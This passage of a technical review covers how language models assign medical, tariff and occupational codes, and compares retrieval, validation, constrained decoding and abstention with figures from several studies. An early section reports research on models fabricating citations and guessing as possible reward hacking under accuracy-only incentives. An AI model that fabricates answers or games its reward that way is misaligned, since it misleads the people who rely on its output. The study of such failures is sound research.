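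Kalai, Nachum and colleagues published a later version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, in Nature in May 2026. They call tests that state their penalties "open rubric" evaluations and suggest converting existing tests to this form.

The argument does not quite cover an item that no code fits, because its proof assumes that some answer would earn the point. If a model has ruled out every option, *p* is 0 and a guess earns no more than abstaining. The scoring rule thus rewards guessing when a model is unsure, but it doesn't explain why GPT-5-mini chose 1.618 after calculating 1.58198. A learned habit might explain that choice. Ordinary multiple-choice tests almost always include the correct answer, so a model tuned for them may learn to treat every list as if it contained one.

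One of several replies to Kalai and colleagues is that invented answers follow from the design of language models, not from incentives. *Stemming Hallucination in Language Models Using a Licensing Oracle* (2025) defends this view, citing a proof that no computable model can learn every computable truth. But a model that can't know everything can still decline to answer, as Kalai and colleagues point out. The reply also doesn't explain errors on questions that the model had solved three times.

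A second reply is that models learn to answer from a different reward, the human ratings developers train them on. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that raters prefer answers that agree with them. If raters also prefer a specific code to an admission that none fits, changing the tests would solve only part of the problem.

The most direct experiment concerns invented citations. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) compared versions of the same open-weight models before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. On questions about obscure but real works, the estimated share of replies with a fake citation rose from 4.8% before this training to 56.7% after. Asking for citations raised the rate from 34% to 74% in the versions with assistant training but lowered it from 9% to under 1% in those without it.

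These results fit the idea that training rewards answers that look well supported. But most of the increase had already occurred by the end of the first stage, in which models imitate example answers and aren't rewarded for a successful guess. Naboulsi also predicted a steeper rise for obscure works than for famous ones, but didn't find it. Naboulsi concludes "possibly, but not proven", because a model that simply follows the instruction to cite something would behave the same way. The equivalent in a coding system would be a model that treats the demand for a code as binding.

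GPT-5.5's results in PhantomFill also suggest that guessing is not a complete explanation. If training had taught the model to guess whenever it lacked an answer, it should have guessed in prose too, but it declined in 39 of 40 prose trials.

### How far the results apply to code lists

No single explanation covers all the models. None of these experiments used an official code list, but each resembles a situation that occurs in coding.

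| Result | Best-supported explanation | Similar coding situation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in PhantomFill | Treats the format as binding | A required code field that doesn't accept NONE |
| Small open-weight models in PhantomFill | Doesn't notice or guesses | A small model that could return NONE but doesn't |
| GPT-5-mini's printed replies in Kim and Jung | Notices but picks the nearest option | A menu without the right code |
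| Decision models in Munot's legal cases | Doesn't notice | A menu of codes that all resemble the item |

The effect of the format probably carries over best to medical coding. A code field, like PhantomFill's sentiment menu, holds one fixed value and has no room to express doubt. If GPT-5.5 received the note about six incisions and a menu without 37799 or NONE, it might well return 37765, even if it would explain the problem correctly in prose.

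Usman withheld the evidence, so a model only had to notice that the replies were missing. An operation note, however, contains plenty of evidence, but the code list has no entry that matches it. The model has to compare the note with each entry to find that out, which should be harder unless the mismatch is as obvious as that between a criminal indictment and a list of civil cases.

The percentages carry over much less well. Sonnet's rate changed from 90% to 0% between posts and tickets, so a rate measured on one subject may reveal little about another. Mathematics is probably an easy case, because a model can calculate the answer before it looks at the options. In a smaller test on mixed subjects, GPT-5-mini chose a wrong option on 42.2% of the questions it had reliably solved, compared with 12.8% in mathematics. The mixed-subject questions also had fewer options, so the subject may not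 account for the whole difference. For coding, Kim and Jung's mathematics figures are more likely to be too low than too high, especially if the software requires a code with no reasoning.

Code lists also have residual entries, which these tests lack. An instruction that no code may fit could therefore lead a model to decline items that belong under an "other" code, much as the printed "none of these" caused over-abstention in Eltahir and colleagues' study. A developer should test the instruction on such items as well as on items that fit nowhere.

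The full diagnosis list is usually too long to give a model, so software searches for the few entries most similar to the document. If none of them is right, the model gets a short list of near matches, the kind Munot's models seldom rejected.

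## Looking codes up: retrieval and checking against the list

Retrieval, in which a model picks from search results instead of recalling a code, prevents nearly all fabricated codes but far fewer unsupported ones.

### The five steps

A typical system works like this:

1. Extract the item. A model reads the document and writes down each thing that needs a code, such as "dilated cardiomyopathy". If it misreads the document, the result may be an unsupported code that later steps can't catch, because they often work only from the extracted words.
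2. Search the list. Software compares the item with every entry and returns the closest ones. If it loads the edition for the date of the visit, the results can't include retired codes or codes from other lists. They may not include the right code either.
3. Show the candidates. The model sees each candidate's code and description, so it can copy a code instead of recalling one. This prevents most fabricated codes, though the model can still write one from memory.
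4. Choose. The model returns one candidate or replies that none fits. A good choice here prevents an unsupported code.
5. Check. Software looks up the returned code in the same edition of the list and rejects it if it isn't there. This catches every fabricated code but no unsupported ones.

The last step can be stricter and accept only codes that were among the candidates. It then also rejects real codes that the model recalled from memory. Some systems instead block invalid codes as the model writes.

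### Why a search always finds something

Most of these searches use an embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers, or vector, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. A common measure of similarity between vectors *a* and *b* is the cosine, *a*·*b* / (|*a*| |*b*|), which is 1 when they point the same way and close to 0 when they have little in common. The software ranks all entries by this score and returns the top few.

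A search for the five nearest entries always returns five, even when the text is unrelated to any of them. The obvious remedy is to discard every entry whose similarity score falls below a fixed cut-off. Suppose a clinic searches CPT for codes to match three operation notes. The scores below are invented.

| Operation note | Nearest entry | Score | Correct code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varicose veins removed from one leg through 14 small incisions | 37765 (10 to 20 incisions) | 0.91 | 37765 |
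| Varicose veins removed from one leg through six small incisions | 37765 (10 to 20 incisions) | 0.88 | 37799 |
| "Microphleb. L leg x12" | 37765 (10 to 20 incisions) | 0.67 | 37765 |

No cut-off gets all three right. Rejecting 37765 for the six-incision note requires a cut-off above 0.88, which would also reject the correct code for the abbreviated note. Similarity mostly reflects the topic and wording, and the number of incisions is a small part of the text.

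The search may not return the correct code for the six-incision note, because the code's title, "Unlisted procedure, vascular surgery", has almost nothing in common with the note. If the code scored 0.41 and ranked twentieth, a search for the top five entries would miss it. A cut-off score is still useful for rejecting text unrelated to the codes, such as the shopping list. The developer has to set the cut-off using examples with known answers, and reset it for each code list and embedding model, because scores from different models aren't comparable.

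Another safeguard is to add "none of these" and the relevant residual codes to the candidates, whatever their scores. The model can then decline, or return 37799 when that is the right code. But many models rarely choose "none of these" when the other options are close matches, so this probably isn't enough on its own.

The model can also check one candidate at a time, comparing the document with the entry's full definition and its exclusion notes, which list what the entry does not cover. For 37765, it would have to confirm that the document describes varicose veins, one leg and 10 to 20 incisions. The six-incision note fails on the last point, even if its similarity score is high. If every specific candidate fails, the software tries the residual codes and then returns the escape value. This check takes more model calls and may reject a correct code if the document leaves out a detail.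 The model should therefore report "not stated" separately from "contradicted", because a missing detail should prompt a question.

### What 33 models did with search results

Anjos de Almeida and colleagues tested how models choose ICPC-2 primary care codes from search results. They searched 73,563 expressions linked to codes, gave each model between 10 and 200 results, and told it to return an empty answer if no result was good enough.

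Most models chose only from the retrieved codes, so they rarely invented any, but they also seldom returned an empty answer. In one published example, a model gave a code for an unintelligible expression. For 16% of the expressions, none of the top ten results had a correct code, so the best reply was an empty one. Extending the list to 200 results reduced this share only to 13%.

Always taking the first search result gave an F1 of 80.4%. The best model, GPT-4.5 preview, reached 87.4%, so the models' judgment added at most seven points. Of the 33 models, 28 beat the first result with at least one list length. To estimate the benefit of a perfect search, Anjos de Almeida and colleagues also scored the models on only the expressions for which the search had found a correct code. The models' scores were at most about 4% higher on these expressions.

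A wrong code lowered F1, while an empty answer lowered it only if the results contained a correct code. So the models would have scored higher by declining when every result was wrong, but the prompt didn't explain the scoring.

Very small models had other problems. Llama 3.2 1B followed the answer format in only 1.5% of its replies. According to *Large Language Models as Medical Codes Selectors*, an earlier version of the study that reports results for every model, the F1 of a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model fell from 51% to 13% when the number of retrieved candidates rose from ten to 100. A developer using a small model should keep the candidate list short.

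The study used one simple prompt, ran each test once and covered only models from 2025 or earlier. The expressions came without the clinical notes that a coder would normally have. The human coders accepted A23, a code for risk factors, for "irregular use of a medicine", although none of the searchable expressions was related to it. A system that declines whenever the search finds nothing suitable would therefore sometimes decline an item that has a code.

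### When the search misses the right entry

A search for the code that fits a job description can miss the right entry, especially when that entry is a residual one. In *Automatic Occupational Coding through Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Langezaal, van den Broek and colleagues (2026) tested a system called OPERAG on 36,062 job descriptions from a study of lymphoma in East Asia. The codes came from ISCO-88, an international list with 390 detailed occupation groups. OPERAG retrieved 30 entries for each job, and a small open-weight model, Qwen3-14B, narrowed them to five and chose one.

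OPERAG matched the human coders' answer for 42.6% of the jobs. Three older tools did so for 18% to 26%, while human coding centers agreed with each other on 51% to 56%. For 12.2% of the jobs, the right code was not among the 30 entries retrieved for the model to choose from.

OPERAG did particularly badly on one residual code, 3439, "Administrative associate professionals not classified elsewhere". This code was the right answer for 4.9% of the jobs, but OPERAG got only 1.5% of those right. Langezaal and colleagues report that the search often failed to retrieve this entry, probably because job descriptions such as "Director" don't resemble its wording. The unlisted code in the clinic example would be hard to find for the same reason.

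Exclusion notes, which list similar jobs that belong in other groups, may also mislead the search. OPERAG stored these notes together with each group's definition. An embedding model is unlikely to distinguish included jobs from excluded ones, so an exclusion note could make an entry look more similar to the jobs it excludes. A developer could leave the notes out of the searchable text and show them to the language model only when it chooses a code.

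The model also tended to be too specific. Human coders used 6110, a general code for crop growers, when a description didn't support a more detailed one. OPERAG got only 3.9% of these jobs right and gave 47.3% of them the code for field crop and vegetable growers (6111). A similar error in diagnosis coding would be naming a type of pneumonia when the record says only "pneumonia".

The test can't show whether OPERAG would decline when it should. Langezaal and colleagues left out 117 jobs that human coders had marked as impossible to code. If the model returned anything other than a single code, the software prompted it again until it did, so a refusal in prose would only have triggered another attempt.

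### Searching helps most with the last digits of a tariff code

In *HSCodeComp*, Yang, Lan and colleagues (2025) asked models for the ten-digit tariff codes of 632 products from an online shop. The last four digits are specific to a country. The table compares GPT-5 working from memory with GPT-5 in SmolAgents, a program that lets it search the web. Both setups received the product's picture and description.

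| | First six digits correct | All ten digits correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 60.0% | 29.3% |
| GPT-5 with search | 62.4% | 46.8% |
| Human experts | – | 95.0% |

Searching raised ten-digit accuracy by 17.5 percentage points but six-digit accuracy by only 2.4. When GPT-5 had the first six digits right, it completed the code correctly 49% of the time without search and 75% of the time with it. This is probably because the national digits are easy to look up but hard to remember, whereas the first six depend on judging what the product is.

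As would be expected, Yang and colleagues found that systems with search gave far fewer nonexistent and outdated codes than models without it, and that most of the search systems' remaining errors were real, current codes for the wrong goods.

Accuracy also depended on the order of the steps. One system, WebSailor, prompted GPT-5 to reason at length first, and the model often chose a full code before searching. Accuracy was 35.4% in that setup and 40.8% when the model searched without reasoning first. Giving SmolAgents the experts' written decision rules lowered its accuracy from 46.8% to 43.8%, so access to rules doesn't ensure that a model applies them well.

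*A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification*, published in May 2026, tests a more controlled way to use the rules. Its software retrieves about 40 four-digit headings and narrows them to about ten, which the model then compares with the official chapter and exclusion notes. The model can demote a heading because of an exclusion note alone. With Qwen3.6-plus, the system got the first six digits right for 64.2% of the HSCodeComp products, slightly above the 62.4% for GPT-5 with search, but both the model and the method were different. Neither paper covers models released since May 2026.

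In the workflow paper, the system chose the wrong four-digit heading for 158 products. The search had missed the right heading in 35 of these cases. In 102 others, the right heading was still a candidate after the comparison with the notes, but the model ranked another one first. A better search would therefore have fixed fewer than a quarter of the errors.

HSCodeComp's answer key may be wrong for other products besides the phone display discussed earlier. For a self-adhesive plastic screen film, the key gives 3926.90, a basket code for plastic articles, while the system chose 3919.90, which names self-adhesive plastic film. An expert reviewed all 226 cases where the system and the key disagreed at six digits, and judged the system's answer better supported in 96 and the key's in 34. Another 83 were debatable and 13 had faulty data. Counting the 96 and the 13 as correct would make the system's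 accuracy 81.5% (515 of 632), although the paper gives 85.8%. The expert saw another language model's verdict on each case first, which may have influenced the result.

Every product has an HS code, so neither test measures whether a model declines when no entry fits. The film shows a related error, where a residual code replaces a specific one. Adding residual codes to every candidate list could make this error more common, so the model should choose a residual code only after rejecting the specific entries.

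### What happens when a code fails the check

Software can reject a code that isn't in the list, or it can try to repair it. Park and colleagues did some of each when they built Synthetic Hospital. A model, Kimi 2.5, proposed a name and an ICD-10-CM code for each diagnosis. Software then worked through these steps, stopping at the first that succeeded:

| Step | Share of 53,746 diagnosis mentions |
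|---|---|
| Accept the proposed code if it is a billable code in the 2025 list | 83.2% |
| Find an entry whose description is identical to the diagnosis name | 0.2% |
| Take the entry with the most similar description, if it scores at least 0.70 | 4.3% |
| Keep the proposed code but flag it as unvalidated | 7.3% |
| Leave the diagnosis without a code | 5.0% |

The first step never compares the code with the diagnosis, so it passes codes that the diagnosis doesn't support. One of the paper's examples may include such an error. A patient arrives confused, with a dangerous complication of diabetes called hyperosmolar hyperglycemic state, and the software validates E11.01. In ICD-10-CM, E11.01 is for type 2 diabetes with this complication and a coma, and E11.00 is for the same condition without a coma. The paper's summary of the case mentions confusion but no coma.

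The third step, a fuzzy match, can turn a fabricated code into an unsupported one. Suppose a model writes "Hyperthyroidism, unspecified" (an overactive thyroid) and the nonexistent code E05.99. No entry has exactly that description, because ICD-10-CM calls the condition thyrotoxicosis. The software then scores similar descriptions by doubling the number of matching characters and dividing by the combined length of the two texts. "Hypothyroidism, unspecified" has 26 matching characters, and the texts are 28 and 27 characters long, so the score is 52/55, or about 0.945. Because this is far above the 0.70 cutoff, the software assigns the patient E03.9, the code for an underactive thyroid.

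This example is invented, but the arithmetic shows how weak a threshold of 0.70 is for medical terms, where a few letters can reverse the meaning. The repair also makes the error harder to find, because a lookup would have caught E05.99 but will accept E03.9. For diagnoses in SNOMED CT, Park and colleagues required a fuzzy match of at least 0.95, which would have narrowly rejected this pair. A table of synonyms would be safer still, because it could link "hyperthyroidism" to the right entry.

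The fourth step keeps codes that failed the lookup, which is acceptable only if they stay flagged. Synthetic Hospital scores diagnoses by the first three characters of the code, so a flagged code can still receive credit even though it would be invalid on an insurance claim.

Automatic repair is safest when an official source gives exactly one replacement. Software can change 999999 to 999000 on a business tax return without reading anything else. But I42.0 on an October 2026 claim has three possible replacements, and the right one depends on the patient's record, so the software should send the record back to the model or to a person.

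### What Hybrid-Code's guarantee covers

*Hybrid-Code v2* offers a proof that its diagnosis coding system never outputs a nonexistent code. The system collects candidate codes from a small language model and from a knowledge base of 1,500 codes. It then checks whether each code is in the official list, whether the text contains evidence for it, whether the text rules the condition out, whether the condition is current, and whether the code conflicts with an exclusion rule.

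Every code the system outputs is in the list, because the system outputs only codes that pass every check, and the first check rejects any code that isn't in the list. This proof is correct if the software works as described and loads the right edition of the list. But it is no evidence that the codes describe the patient, since it would apply equally to a program that guessed codes at random and kept only those in the list.

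The paper acknowledges that its checks for evidence, negation and timing are approximate, and it does not guarantee that the system will avoid real codes for conditions the patient doesn't have. In its test on 5,000 hospital records, 12% of the system's codes were wrong, although the abstract reports 92% precision, which would imply 8%. A second proof states that every code has supporting evidence "as determined by" the evidence check, which means only that the code passed that check.

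Some of the paper's measurements also contradict the proof. Reportedly, 8% of the output codes were nonexistent when the researchers switched off the negation check, 3% without the exclusion check, and 2% without the timing check. The description implies that the list check was still running, in which case all three figures should be zero. Either the software didn't work as described or these figures count something else. This is a reason for caution about the paper's other rates too, including the 9% and 18% for GPT-4.

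The guarantee also doesn't prevent a system from abstaining too often, since one that returned no codes at all would satisfy it. In one of the paper's examples, the system returns nothing for "History of atrial fibrillation" because the condition is in the past. The paper counts this as correct, but ICD-10-CM has codes for past illnesses, including Z86.79 for a personal history of other circulatory diseases.

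## Restricting the output to valid codes

Constrained decoding prevents the model from writing a nonexistent code, whereas a lookup rejects one after it has been written. At each step, software blocks every token that can't lead to a permitted output, and the model chooses among the rest. The output is therefore always on the list. When no code on the list fits the item, the method can turn a refusal or a fabricated code into a listed code that doesn't fit, which is harder to catch.

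### A tree of permitted digits

For Harmonized System (HS) codes, software can store the list as a prefix tree, in which codes that begin with the same digits share a branch. Suppose the list had only four codes: 020649 (other frozen pork offal), 391000 (silicones in primary forms), 401110 (new car tyres) and 401120 (new bus and lorry tyres). The tree would then permit these digits on the way to a tyre code:

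| Written so far | Permitted next digits |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0, 3, 4 |
| 4 | 0 |
| 40 | 1 |
| 401 | 1 |
| 4011 | 1, 2 |
| 40111 | 0 |

The model still computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Kim and colleagues, who use such a tree for all 5,612 HS subheadings, add 0 to the score of each permitted digit and minus infinity to every other score. Softmax then gives the blocked tokens a probability of exactly zero and scales up the others so that they again add up to 1. If *p*(*v*) is the model's own probability for token *v*, the new probability is:

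*q*(*v*) = *p*(*v*) / α if *v* is permitted, and 0 if it is not

Here α is the sum of *p* over all permitted tokens. Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026) call it the feasible mass in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*. The mask changes little when α is close to 1, because the model would almost certainly have produced a permitted token anyway, but it removes almost all of the model's probability when α is close to 0.

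Reddy and colleagues measure this distortion with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of ln(*q*/*p*) weighted by *q*. For every permitted token, *q*/*p* equals 1/α, so the average is −ln α. The distortion is 0 when α is 1 and grows without limit as α approaches 0. The distortion over a whole code is the sum of the distortions at each step.

The tree has to come from the edition of the list that applies to the item. With the current ICD-10-CM tree, a model that writes the retired code I42.0 from memory has to add a 0, 1 or 9, even if it has no basis for choosing among them.

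### How the mask hides the model's doubt

Suppose an invoice includes an hour of consulting, and software prompts a model for the HS code of the consulting, using the four-code tree. The HS covers only goods, so no code fits. The model gives a probability of 0.93 to words that would begin a sentence such as "This is a service, so it has no HS code". It gives 0.04 to the digit 4, 0.02 to 3 and 0.01 to 0.

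The feasible mass is 0.04 + 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.07. Dividing by 0.07 raises the probabilities of the three digits to 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14, and the distortion is −ln 0.07, or 2.66 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If the software picks the most probable digit, 4, the tree allows only one option for each of the next three digits, and the hour of consulting is coded as a tyre. The finished code does not show that the model had put 93% of its probability on a sentence.

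Masking can even make one digit look almost certain. If the model had given 0.069 to the digit 4 and 0.0005 to each of the others, masking would have raised the probability of 4 to almost 99%.

Adding NONE to the tree helps only if the model is likely to use it. The table compares the original setup with one in which the tree permits NONE but the prompt never mentions it, and one in which the prompt also explains NONE. All the probabilities are invented.

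| | Codes only | NONE permitted but not explained | NONE permitted and explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| NONE before masking | – | 0.005 | 0.90 |
| Other words before masking | 0.93 | 0.925 | 0.03 |
| Feasible mass α | 0.07 | 0.075 | 0.97 |
| NONE after masking | – | 0.07 | 0.93 |
| Digits 4, 3 and 0 after masking | 0.57, 0.29, 0.14 | 0.53, 0.27, 0.13 | 0.04, 0.02, 0.01 |
| Distortion in nats | 2.66 | 2.59 | 0.03 |

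A model that hasn't been trained or prompted to use NONE declines in other words, which the mask still discards. Explaining NONE in the prompt shifts most of the probability of declining to that token, which the mask permits.

### How the mask skews the choice among valid outputs

Masking one step at a time also changes the relative chances of the permitted outputs. Dang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, show this with strings of three binary digits. A model gives all eight strings the same probability, and the rule permits only those with exactly one 1, namely 001, 010 and 100. Each should end up with a probability of 1/3, but the mask produces a different result:

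1. The first digit may be 0 or 1, so each keeps its probability of 1/2.
2. After 0, the second digit may also be 0 or 1, and the third is then forced. The strings 001 and 010 therefore get 1/4 each.
3. After 1, only 00 can follow, so 100 gets the whole 1/2.

The software chose the first digit without accounting for how much of what could follow was invalid. In general, masking divides an output's original probability by the product of the total probabilities the model gave to the allowed tokens at each step. This unfairly favors an output if the model would probably have continued from the same opening to something invalid.

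This matters for declining, because a model that is inclined to invent codes has a lot of probability on such openings. Suppose the drug-trafficking indictment comes with the courts' civil list and NONE as a permitted output. The model writes one digit at a time and has only three outputs in mind:

| Output | Model's own probability | After step-by-step masking | Rescaled fairly |
|---|---|---|---|
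| 626 (nonexistent) | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 625 (civil seizure in drug cases) | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| NONE | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

Without the mask, the model gives NONE four times the probability of 625. But the first digit 6 has a probability of 0.60, most of which comes from the fabricated code 626. The mask blocks only the final 6, and by then the model can no longer switch to NONE, so all of the probability of 626 passes to 625.

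Ye, Jain and colleagues (2025) propose a correction in *Efficient and Asymptotically Unbiased Constrained Decoding for Large Language Models*. Their software generates an output with the mask, multiplies the feasible masses along its path, and uses the product as the probability of accepting the output. If it rejects the output, it tries again, up to a limit. In this example, it would accept NONE every time but 625 only one time in six, which restores the fair split of 0.80 to 0.20. Dang and colleagues instead develop several partial outputs in parallel and reweight them as they grow. One version of their method also estimates how likely each continuation is, and that version ran 3 to 10 times slower than ordinary generation.

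Because codes are short, a developer can get the same fair split by letting the model write freely and retrying until it produces a permitted code. Here that would take two attempts on average. The discarded attempts are also useful, because repeated outputs of 626 are a good reason to have a person review the indictment.

If the tree leaves out NONE, every permitted output in the consulting example is wrong. No correction method can fix this, because these methods only restore the model's relative probabilities among the permitted outputs.

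### Tariff codes from a container terminal

Kim and colleagues tested the full HS tree on 23,355 cargo descriptions from the Port of Busan, using eleven small open-weight models (1 to 14 billion parameters). They tested each model with and without extra training on 60% of the descriptions. Their complete method, TRIE-HSA, also trains the model to give similar representations to descriptions from the same chapter or heading. The table shows how often all six digits matched the reference code.

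| Setup | Mean of 11 models | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 14.0% | 21.8% | 11.3% |
| Mask without extra training | 11.3% | 31.3% | 1.5% |
| Trained classifier | 27.7% | 38.7% | 29.8% |
| Mask with extra training | 62.7% | 70.1% | 66.4% |
| TRIE-HSA | 64.0% | 71.6% | 67.1% |

Without extra training, the mask helped the Gemma and Qwen models but made the Llama and Phi models much worse. Kim and colleagues attribute this to how the models split numbers into tokens. Gemma and Qwen use one token per digit, whereas Llama and Phi tend to group digits, for example splitting 01234567890 into 012, 345, 678 and 90. The tree permitted only single digits, so it blocked the tokens that Llama and Phi would normally have used. A DeepSeek model also did badly, falling from 7.5% to 1.3%, because it had been trained to reason before answering and the mask prevented this.

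A developer can avoid the first problem by building the tree from the model's own tokens, so that 401 is a permitted first token if some code begins with those digits. Kim and colleagues instead trained the models with the mask on, which worked for every family. But they did not train any model to write codes without the mask, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the rise to about 63% came from the mask and how much from the training.

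The reference codes also came from a model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, because the terminal had no official ones. The accuracy figures therefore measure agreement with Gemini. For a shipment described only as "neckbones", Gemini treated the bones as pig bones, and a model that treated them as another animal's would have been marked wrong.

TRIE-HSA has no way to decline, but Kim and colleagues tested shortening codes. The best model was much less reliable when it gave its chosen digits a low probability. For "Pirelli brand tyres", it assigned a probability above 99% to each of the first four digits, 4011, but only 33% to the fifth, which depends on the type of vehicle. The researchers dropped the last level or levels of a code, starting at the first digit with a probability below 60%. This shortened 22% of the test codes. In 508 cases it removed an error and left a correct shorter code, while in 360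 it removed correct digits. They suggest sending the uncertain remainder to an expert.

This is a sensible way to handle missing information, but a poor test for items that no code fits, because the probabilities are calculated after the mask is applied. As in the consulting example, a digit can then reach 99% even if the model had put most of its probability on a "nothing fits" answer before the mask.

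### What happened when models could still decline

A grammar, the set of rules that defines which outputs the software permits, can make a model decline less often even when it includes NONE. Lee (2026) measured this in *Repair, Not Improvement* using MetaTool, a test in which a model reads a user's request and names the right software tool from a list of ten. Lee drew 200 pairs of items. Both items in a pair had the same request, but only one had a suitable tool in its list. The right answer for the other was None, and the prompt included an instruction to return None when no tool applied.

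Three Qwen3 models answered every item in English and Korean under three conditions:

- Free: the model could write up to 256 tokens.
- One line: the software stopped the model at the end of the first line.
- Grammar: the model had one line and could write only one of the ten tool names or None.

The prompt was identical in all three. With five repetitions, this came to 36,000 requests. This table shows how often the models correctly declined when no tool was suitable:

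| Model and language | Free | One line | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, English | 65.0% | 59.0% | 35.5% |
| 0.6B, Korean | 64.0% | 44.0% | 63.5% |
| 1.7B, English | 77.0% | 74.5% | 50.5% |
| 1.7B, Korean | 73.0% | 61.5% | 48.5% |
| 4B, English | 57.0% | 57.0% | 48.2% |
| 4B, Korean | 58.2% | 57.7% | 59.7% |

When the list did contain a suitable tool, the models named it this often:

| Model and language | Free | One line | Grammar |
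|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, English | 26.0% | 16.5% | 43.0% |
| 0.6B, Korean | 18.5% | 6.0% | 38.5% |
| 1.7B, English | 33.8% | 34.0% | 45.0% |
| 1.7B, Korean | 30.9% | 30.5% | 41.0% |
| 4B, English | 12.9% | 66.6% | 72.5% |
| 4B, Korean | 6.0% | 55.2% | 68.7% |

Restricting the output with the grammar lowered correct abstention by up to 29.5 percentage points compared with unrestricted output. The drop was statistically significant in four of the six combinations of model and language, and no combination had a significant rise. The share of correct tool choices rose in all six.

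This loss could easily go unnoticed in overall accuracy. Suppose a coding system with the 1.7B model's English rates processed 1,000 items, including 50 that no code fits. Adding the grammar would raise overall accuracy from 36% to 45%, but it would also double the number of no-fit items handled wrongly, from about 12 to about 25.

A grammar both stops the reply early and restricts its words, and the one-line condition separates these two effects. For the smallest model in Korean, stopping early lowered correct abstention by 20 points and restricting the words then raised it by 19.5, so comparing only free writing with the grammar would have shown almost no effect. In English, stopping early lowered the same model's correct abstention by 6 points, and restricting the words lowered it by another 23.5.

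Lee argues that the grammar repairs unreadable replies but doesn't improve the model's judgment. Across all the models, it turned 698 wrong one-line replies into correct abstentions, and 545 of these had contained no readable answer. The 4B model's large gain in naming tools also came mostly from format, because without the grammar it often named several tools at once, which Lee counted as wrong. In a wider set of 16 models, though, the grammar's benefit depended on how many items a model had got wrong and not clearly on whether the replies were unreadable, so repair is not the only possible explanation.

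The software always chose the most probable token, and a mask can't change that choice if it permits the token. Apart from ties, every correct abstention lost to the grammar must therefore have contained a token that the grammar forbade. The models were probably declining in some other form, perhaps with different wording or punctuation. In Usman's PhantomFill test, five open-weight models almost never used an escape value under enforced decoding, which is further evidence that permitting one isn't enough.

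Lee's results on feasible mass partly fit this account. For the two larger models, the grammar was more likely to break a correct abstention when it removed more of the probability mass at the first token. For the 4B model in English, the grammar broke 9% of correct abstentions in the band where it removed the least mass and 71% in the band where it removed the most, although each band contained few items. The smallest model showed no such pattern.

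All the models were small, and no published test repeats this comparison on a frontier model or an official code list. Lee also ran the models as plain text predictors, which is not how developers normally use them. In a separate check with the usual chat format and no grammar, the share of the smallest model's English replies that were unreadable fell from 48.5% to 1.8%, so a grammar would have far fewer replies to repair.

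The same check also shows a limit to using feasible mass, α, as a warning sign. In chat format, the grammar would typically have removed between 85% and 100% of the probability for the first token, because the models tended to begin with a phrase such as "tool:" before the answer. A developer who sent every item with a low α to a person would therefore send nearly all of them.

### The dispute over the cost of formats

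Researchers disagreed in 2026 about how much accuracy a model loses when it has to follow a strict format. According to Lee, a paper called *The Format Tax* found that asking for a format cost 3.9 points on average and enforcing it with a mask cost only another 1.6. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, blames the mask instead. Verma gave three models 200 school mathematics problems and compared free answers, answers after a request for JSON, and answers with JSON enforced:

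| Model | Free | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9% | 95.1% | 93.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8% | 79.5% | 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9% | 80.5% | 55.2% |

Enforcing JSON lowered Llama's score by 25.3 points compared with asking for JSON in the prompt. But the other two models did slightly better with enforced JSON than with no required format, so how much enforcement lowers the score depends on both the model and the baseline.

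Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) defend masking in *Constrained Decoding*. In their tests of open-source models, masking matched or beat free generation when both used the same prompt and expected format, with gains of up to 17.4%. They also offer a proof that masking can't lower the probability of the correct answer. Masking divides that probability by the product of the total probabilities of the allowed tokens at each step, and this product is never more than 1.

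The proof relies on two conditions that matter for coding. First, the format must permit the correct answer, as Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge. The consulting example without NONE doesn't meet this condition, so all the probability the mask removes from blocked outputs goes to wrong codes. Second, the reasoning before the answer must stay the same. If the mask also restricts the reasoning, accuracy may go up or down, which might explain Llama's loss in Verma's test.

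Results from Reddy and colleagues support this explanation. In one of their examples, a model had to solve 3(2*x* − 1) = 81 and put the answer straight into JSON. It wrote 27, the value of 2*x* − 1, instead of the correct answer, 14. They then let models write an unrestricted draft first and applied the mask only to the final answer. For a model with 1 billion parameters, this raised accuracy on school mathematics from 15.2% to 39.0%.

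The dispute is therefore mainly about tasks where the permitted outputs include the right answer, and there the harm from restricting the output seems manageable if the model can reason first. It doesn't settle how restriction affects abstention, where the evidence suggests that small models get worse. Lee cites another study, by Jonggeun Lee and colleagues, in which restricting small models to a fixed set of answers in English also made them pick the right tool more often but decline correctly less often. Verma found that three models refrained from calling a tool when none was suitable between 46% and 91.5% of the time, but the results don't compare each model's rate with and without an enforced format.

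A mask has limited benefits. It guarantees that a finished code is in the list, and the software does not need to extract the code from a paragraph. It also adds little time. Verma found that enforced JSON slowed generation by a factor of 1.05 to 1.27, and Kim and colleagues found no measurable slowdown.

A valid output can still be wrong. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on extracting facts from documents into JSON. Most followed the required structure in well over 90% of cases, but the best model got only 83.0% of the values exactly right on ordinary text. When Verma enforced a format for tool calls, the share of valid calls from Qwen3-8B rose from 84.5% to 100%, but the share of correct calls rose only from 52.0% to 57.5%. Enforcing the format did not help two other models whose calls were already valid.

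Looking up the code after the model has finished catches the same nonexistent codes that a mask would block. It also leaves the failed attempt visible, whereas a mask replaces it with a valid code that looks like any other. If a model rarely invents codes, letting it write freely and looking up the code afterward is probably better. A mask makes more sense for a small model whose replies are often unreadable, provided that the format includes a usable way to decline.

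### Designing the escape value and the reason field

The escape value has to appear in both the grammar and the prompt, with the same spelling. The developer should explain in the prompt when to use it, and check how the model declines without the grammar. If the model usually declines by writing "None" and the grammar permits only `NO_CODE_ASSIGNED`, the mask will block that response.

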